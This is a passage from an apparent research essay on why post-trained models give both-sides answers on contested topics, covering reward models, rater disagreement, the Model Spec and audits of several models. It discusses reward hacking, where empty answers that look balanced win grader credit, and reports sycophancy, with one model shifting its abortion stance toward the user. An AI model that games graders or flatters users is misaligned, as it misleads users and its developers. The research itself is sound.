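If a model's answers match its developer's rule, that doesn't prove the rule caused them. OpenAI says the Model Spec is in many ways descriptive and is usually aimed zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. PARETO's ratings suggest that people on both sides tend to approve of balanced answers, so raters could have produced the habit before OpenAI wrote it down. The rule and the raters' preferences probably now reinforce each other.

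The models don't fully follow the rules either. OpenAI lists several reasons, including training that lags behind new versions of its Model Spec and models that generalize in unintended ways. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models do better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies.

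A developer could separate the causes by training one model twice on the same human comparisons, once with a balance rule and once without, and counting the both-sides answers each version gives. None of the three companies appears to have published such a test.

### What a balance rule leaves open

Suppose a rule adds 1 to the reward of every balanced answer. That bonus will usually decide between a balanced answer and a one-sided one, but it cancels when both answers are balanced, so surface features such as length still decide between those. If one balanced answer is longer and the reward model gives it 0.36 more, as in the best fit for the two-camp example, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the longer answer's odds by about 37.

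A rule can affect length indirectly, because two sets of arguments usually take more words than one. The examples that accompany a rule can guide length and style more directly. OpenAI says those in the Model Spec also demonstrate the style it wants. Its sample answer on taxing the wealthy has a paragraph of about 60 words for each side and a closing sentence about the values at stake, with no headings or lists. PARETO's balanced answers follow a similar template.

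One of OpenAI's sample answers on affirmative action begins by calling it a complex topic. OpenAI marks nearly the same opening as a violation when the question is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A model trained on such examples could learn to call contested topics complex as well as to give balanced answers about them.

Gaebler and colleagues asked for candidate answers on political items to be about 120 to 160 words long, with no headers. Whatever the weights on those items, the models learned from answers of similar length and layout, so the experiment can't show how a balance rule interacts with a preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

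OpenAI also adjusts style separately from political balance. It updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut unnecessary caveats, and GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to write fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. Neither announcement mentions political balance. If ChatGPT's political answers got shorter after May, the balance rule is probably not the reason.

The more serious problem is that a useless answer can look balanced to a grader. Anthropic checked its even-handedness scores by having GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

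Training against such a grader would discourage one-sided answers far more than empty ones. Suppose a well-argued both-sides answer always gets the full point for balance, an empty one in the same template gets it 90% of the time, and a one-sided answer never does. If everything else is equal and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the empty answer about 8,100 times as often as the one-sided one, but the well-argued answer only 2.7 times as often as the empty one. A modest bonus for brevity could make the empty answer more common than the well-argued one. Human raters who skim can also give empty answers credit for balance.

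A judge model can also reward what a rule discourages, even when it is given the rule. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but when Gemma ranked answers given the full text, the weights that best fit its rankings rewarded sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues could see the error because sycophancy was a separate item with its own weight, and they corrected it by adding a penalty. The same error would have been much harder to find in an ordinary reward model.

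## What models' answers on contested topics show

People outside a company can't see the rewards it uses in training, but they can read its models' answers. Balanced answers could come from rewarded surface features, raters' shared preference for balance, the reference model, or developers' rules. Each of these causes should leave a different pattern in the answers.

| Explanation | Stance | Length and layout | Both-sides answers | When answers change |
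|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded surface features | Each position keeps its share | Rewarded forms spread, most of all on contested prompts | Spread along with their usual form, even to settled questions | Preference training |
| Shared liking for balance | One-sided answers get rarer on both sides | Grow only as much as two sets of arguments require | Spread on contested prompts but not on settled ones | Preference training |
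| Reference model | Each position keeps its share | Stay as they were | Stay as common as they were | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Written rules | One-sided answers get rarer where the rule applies | Follow the rule's examples | Common where the rule asks for them, rare where it makes an exception | Any stage, or a new release |

Typicality bias would add to the reference model's effect by making its most common answers more common still.

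The prediction that form drifts most on contested prompts does not always hold. Suppose the reward adds a length bonus to a score for substance, and length and substance vary independently in the reference model's answers. In the closed-form solution, the bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer by the same factor on every prompt. With a bonus of 0.1 and β of 0.1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 73% whether or not raters disagree about the substance.

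Extra drift on contested prompts therefore needs a further cause. One is GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. Another is that form and substance can conflict on other prompts, which limits drift there. If long answers to mathematics questions are wrong more often, for example, the reward for accuracy limits their length, but nothing limits length on a contested prompt.

### Llama before and after post-training

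Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 sentence openings to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained model and the version Meta had trained as an assistant. The openings covered contested issues, history, science and everyday subjects.

| Opening | Pretrained model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be… | A right, not a privilege | A complex and sensitive topic, with labeled arguments |
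| Medicare for All would… | Be a disaster | A neutral description of the proposal |
| The Heritage Foundation promotes… | Free enterprise and limited government, in the foundation's own voice | A description of a conservative think tank, with a numbered list |
| The best way to cook a steak is… | To sear it and finish it in the oven | A matter of personal preference, with a numbered list of methods |

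Tam also measured the change inside the model. A classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress gave a direction in the model's activations that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones, and Tam scored each opening by its position along that direction. The scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 before post-training and from −0.011 to 0.388 afterward, a range less than a quarter as wide.

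That figure is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks. Tam found the direction in the post-trained model and warns that the pretrained model's scores have no partisan meaning of their own. The range also depends on the two most extreme openings, which were about the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to extremes, shrank from 0.235 to 0.07. The post-trained model also used only 244 distinct internal features across the 84 openings, compared with 706 in the pretrained model. It may therefore process all openings more similarly, whether or not they are political.

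One of those features responds to numbered items, citations and formal wording in tweets on many subjects. It contributed more than any other feature to the post-trained model's score on 83 of the 84 openings. Five features that track political content, such as attacks on President Biden, were active on some openings in the pretrained model but on none in the post-trained model.

The steak question was the exception among the 84. Tam treats it as a control because both versions of the answer give similar cooking advice, but the form changed much as it did in the political answers. The answer gained a numbered list and an opening that declines to pick a winner. No political rule requires those changes, so at least some of the even-handed manner seems to be a general habit, though a single question is weak evidence.

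The comparison does rule out the raw pretrained model as the only anchor. If post-training had rewarded every answer equally and tied the model to its pretrained self, the assistant would still argue for abortion access and against Medicare for All about as often as before. (Part of the contrast may come from the setting, because a pretrained model continues a text while an assistant replies to a user.)

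The result can't separate the other explanations. Meta used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers and developers fine-tune it on the one that the reward model scores highest, so later fine-tuning examples also reflect those scores. Any rules that Meta gave its writers or raters would have affected the model through the same stages. Meta used no reinforcement learning, though, so GRPO's rescaling played no part in the result.

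Models' stances do shift after pretraining when the format forces a choice. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), pretrained models from three open-weight families scored near the political center, and their instruction-tuned versions scored clearly to the left. Tam argues that such surveys leave no room for a balanced answer, so a model could present both sides when free to do so and still lean left when it has to agree or disagree. A pretrained model can also score near the center without being moderate. Tam's pretrained model took the liberal side on some openings and the conservative side on others, and such answers can average out.

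In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They report that 40% of the two models' responses coincided, and take this as support for the view that RLHF mostly changes style.

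The number doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Eight of the 20 average placements, one for each party on ten issues, were identical. The questions asked where the Republican and Democratic parties stand, so they tested what the models had learned about American politics, not which side the models would take. The content of the answers changed on aid to Black Americans, where the base model put both parties at 1 on a seven-point scale and the chat version put Republicans at 4 and Democrats at 2.

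### What happens to the spread of answers during training

If every answer earns the same reward, training should leave the reference model's distribution of answers unchanged. The closest thing to a test of this across a full set of checkpoints uses requests where no answer is better than another. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,442 such requests, such as one to choose a random popular butterfly, and ran each 30 times on every released stage of Olmo 3 7B. They counted a request as biased if more than 65% of the 30 responses gave the same answer.

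The share of biased requests was 17.8% in the pretrained model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning added the most, but the two later stages together added almost as much. The closed-form solution with a flat reward predicts no increase in those later stages. Either typicality bias or habits learned on other prompts would produce one.

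Vo and colleagues then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered "Monarch" to the plain butterfly request every time and in 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of plain requests but only 13% of scenarios. Training mostly added fixed replies to particular wordings. Biases that persisted when the wording changed rose from 9.8% of requests in the pretrained model to 12.6% at the end of training, while those that disappeared rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

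Stock replies to political questions may depend just as much on wording. Someone who uses one phrasing of the question to count how often a model condemns the death penalty could be measuring a reply that the model doesn't give when the subject comes up in a conversation about a film.

Preference data contain little that openly takes a political side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified 313,609 documents from the preference data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, and found that 1.8% leaned left and 0.3% leaned right. The classifier labeled the rest neutral, which would include a balanced essay on abortion, so more of the documents could be about politics.

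*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) searched UltraFeedback for text related to 32 Supreme Court cases and found some for only 10 of them. An OLMo model's leanings on the cases did not correlate significantly with that text, though 10 cases are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation. If direct comparisons are this scarce, much of what a model does on contested prompts must carry over from other prompts or from supervised fine-tuning. The scarcity also makes it harder for a preference that raters share for balanced political answers to have much effect, unless developers collect comparisons specifically on those topics.

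### Hedging that depends on which group the question names

If a model hedges out of a fixed stylistic habit, it should hedge about equally often when only one name in the question changes. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*. They wrote 23 questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a group should have the right to a fair hearing, and inserted the names of 205 nationalities and stateless peoples. Seven models each answered 4,738 questions.

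Javed and colleagues count an answer as hedged if it mentions an opposing view without strongly refuting it. This is closer to a both-sides answer than to epistemic hedging, but broader than a both-sides answer because it includes answers that endorse the right and only briefly mention opponents. Two language models had to agree before an answer counted as hedged. The researchers consider any hedging on these rights a fault, since the rights belong to everyone.

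Hedging was rare. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged at least once for 2.4% of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 28.6%. Hedging varied by group to a statistically significant degree in four of the seven models.

The study measures that dependence with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With this many groups and answers, chance alone gives a V of about 0.21, so the raw scores can make the dependence look larger than it is. Three of the four models scored between 0.23 and 0.24, and only about five groups encountered any hedging from Claude Sonnet 4. The dependence is clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.31.

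Chance also complicates the claim that a group's name matters more than anything else about it. The study found much lower values for a group's level of armed conflict and for whether it has a state, but chance contributes far less to those values because the variables have only a few categories. The specific right mattered too. For the 23 rights, chance gives about 0.07, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.16. If one subtracts chance from the squared values, the right mattered more than the group for GPT-4.1 but less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

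No model hedged on slavery or torture. On average, models hedged most on taking part in elections, and often on property, protest and displacement. The study includes two answers from the same model about the right of return. When asked about one stateless people, the model plainly answers yes and lists the relevant treaties. Its answer about people from a certain country begins with "complex historical, ethical, and political considerations" and sets out arguments for and against under separate headings, including the government's reasons for expelling a minority.

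The results therefore fit a habit tied to disputed subjects quite well, but not one that applies equally to every question, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model trained on a government's case against a minority's return has an opposing side to present, and it uses the hedging template to do so. Adding "given their history" to the questions increased hedging in all the models, as one would expect if a reminder of past conflict triggers the template.

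The models could have learned to present both sides from a reward for doing so, from fine-tuning examples, or from a rule about controversial topics. Javed and colleagues suggest that hedging may be a side effect of rewarding answers that many different raters would consider harmless. They didn't compare models before and after that training, so the suggestion remains untested.

### Six systems asked about abortion

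In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested whether answers depend on the user's politics. The preregistered experiment had 7,500 conversations with six systems, on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned opinion over seven messages, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. In some conversations, the user asked the question without first revealing an opinion.

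Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer by whether it took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. Timoneda counts an answer that presents both sides and endorses nothing as a refusal, but the table lists it as taking no position. An answer that endorses a middle view counts as taking a position. The last column shows how far the average score moved with each of the four steps from a strongly conservative user to a strongly liberal one.

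| System | No position, user's views unknown | No position, all conversations | Shift in score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | no scored answers |

When the user had revealed nothing, five of the six systems almost never took a position on abortion, even under pressure. This condition matches a contested prompt because nothing in the conversation favors either camp.

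GPT-5.5 was the exception. Its first answers to these users averaged 6.79, on the side of legal abortion and outside the range of 4 to 6 that Timoneda had set in advance as neutral. OpenAI instructs its models to discuss such questions without taking a stance, but GPT-5.5 did not do so here. Timoneda used OpenAI's API, and ChatGPT may act differently because it has its own system prompt.

Once the user's views were known, GPT-5.5's average ranged from 4.82 for strong conservatives to 8.40 for strong liberals. None of the four explanations predicts that stance will follow the user, but the example of the two camps does if the person comparing the answers also wrote the conversation, as on LMArena and in PRISM. If the conversation reveals that person's camp, its comparisons come from only one side and no longer cancel, so the reward model can learn to favor the answer on the user's side.

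Training on evenly divided opinions may also leave a model with a stance that is easy to change. Liu and colleagues tried various interventions to change their trained models' answers. Under the one they call override, models that were neutral after both stages of training changed 58% of their answers, compared with 2% for models that favored the Republican side after both stages.

The shifts in score for systems other than GPT-5.5 are based on few answers. Claude gave only 65 answers that took a position and could be scored. If every answer without a position were given the score that most weakened the pattern, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion would remain. There is clearer evidence that Claude took positions more often with strong conservatives, doing so in 35% of its answers to them and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

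The systems mostly did not give balanced answers on settled questions. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a sympathetic user. On climate change, four systems stated the scientific consensus to all users, with average scores above 9.8 out of 10. In answers to climate skeptics, Gemma took no position nearly half the time, and Grok played down the danger of climate change. If training rewarded the both-sides template and nothing opposed that reward, the template would have appeared in these answers too. Accuracy, fine-tuning examples or rules must therefore be strong enough to keep it out.

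On the pizza question, every system moved toward the user's taste. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to adapt to the user. The result does show that the systems can adapt, but it doesn't show that developers chose the restraint, because a model could also have learned from raters to be careful about abortion and relaxed about pizza.

When the user stated no pizza preference, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma took no position in about 90% of cases or more. The two judges often disagreed about these answers, so Timoneda bases no claim on them. If the results are accurate, the three systems avoid taking sides even on pineapple pizza, which looks more like a general habit, as in the steak answer, than a rule about politics.

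Gemma's 900 answers on abortion also show that a model can stay balanced without setting out both sides. Gemma began with long answers that covered each side, and under pressure it switched to saying that the question has no objective answer, still without choosing a side. DeepSeek and Mistral were less consistent. They mostly declined to choose when asked directly, but their replies to the user's earlier remarks had already leaned toward the user's side. Their balance seems to depend more on being asked a direct question than on the topic.

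Timoneda had also saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, five months before the tests of Grok 4.3. By the second request for a direct answer, Grok 3 took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users, and those answers averaged 9.2. At the same stage, Grok 4.3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 3.9. But when answers without a position were scored as 5, the overall averages were close, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. American opinion on abortion can't have changed enough in five months to explain the difference, so it probably comes from the training data, the raters, the rules or the algorithm. The Grok 3 data were not preregistered and had one judge instead of two.

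The six systems behaved differently despite the same split in public opinion, so that split can't fully explain any system's behavior. But Timoneda tested finished products, so the audit doesn't show which stage of training produced the differences. The surface-feature explanation's most distinctive predictions are about length and layout, which Timoneda didn't measure.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

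No published study appears to test whether disagreement among raters on a prompt predicts how much longer, more formatted or more hedged the answers become across training checkpoints. Bhatia and colleagues come closest. They followed answers to 550 questions about values through training, but they tracked stance and cut answers off at 256 tokens, which would hide much of any growth in length.

An experiment would have to vary rater disagreement to show whether it affects a model's answers. Comparing contested prompts with ordinary ones in an existing model wouldn't be enough, because controversial questions tend to need longer answers whatever the raters think, and developers may train on them differently.

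One way is to collect real votes and vary how much each camp's votes count. For each of 500 contested questions, researchers would prepare six answers: a long and a short version of one in favor, one against and one that gives both sides. Twenty raters, ten from each camp, would compare all 15 pairs. Some raters would see a pair twice, and all could choose "no preference", so that researchers could distinguish firm disagreement from indifference and noise.

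The researchers would then pick half the questions at random and weight the camps equally on those. On the rest, they would give 90% of the weight to one camp, also chosen at random. The answers and raters would be the same in both halves, so only the balance of the votes would differ. The ordinary training data and the source of its labels would also stay the same. The source matters because in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels that simply favored the larger model's answer.

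Olmo 3 would be a convenient starting point because its developers have released every stage. At each checkpoint, the model would answer every question many times, in several wordings and with no limit on length. Let L_q(t) be the average length of the answers to question q at checkpoint t, and let D_q be 1 if its votes were even and 0 if they were lopsided. The analysis would fit

L_q(t) − L_q(0) = a(t) + b(t) · D_q + error.

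Here a(t) is the growth on questions with lopsided votes, and b(t) is the extra growth that disagreement causes. The same equation works for headings, lists, stock phrases, both-sides answers and epistemic hedging, each with its own measure. Presenting two sets of arguments takes more words than presenting one, so the researchers should also compare lengths among both-sides answers alone.

The sign of b(t) for length would help show how the model learns from raters' taste for length. In the two-camp example, an even split gives a length gap of 0.21 between answers on opposite sides. At 90–10 the gap is 0.34, because more raters agree and averaging obscures less of their shared taste. If the model learns a separate length preference for each question, length should grow less where raters disagree, making b(t) negative. If it learns one weight for length across all questions, b(t) should be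 near zero. A clearly positive value would point to something that amplifies small rewards when little else separates the answers.

To test for that amplification, the researchers would repeat the training using GRPO with and without dividing by the spread of the rewards. If rewards on questions that split raters evenly differ mainly because of answer length, the division should make long answers more common on those questions than on lopsided ones. This difference should not appear without the division.

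Further runs would test the remaining explanations one at a time. The first would start from a model fine-tuned on one-sided essays, to test the influence of the reference model. If both-sides answers still became common, raters' votes must have rewarded them. The second would add a bonus for balance to the reward, to show what a written rule contributes beyond those votes. The third would remove both-sides answers from the comparisons, to show whether they can become more common without any rater having voted for them.

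Some effects would not show up within a single run, because a preference learned on one half of the questions can spread to the other half. The researchers would also need complete runs in which the contested questions all have even votes, all have lopsided votes, or are left out, each repeated from several random starts. Liu and colleagues found that the models' preferences also shifted on questions kept out of training, though less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the mix of opinions in the data instead of exaggerating it, so it would be worth testing with and without reasoning.

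The number of questions is about right for detecting a moderate effect. If the change in length has a standard deviation of 60 words across questions, about 250 questions in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-word difference. The 150,000 votes for all 15 pairs would probably be the most expensive part, though PARETO collected even more ratings.
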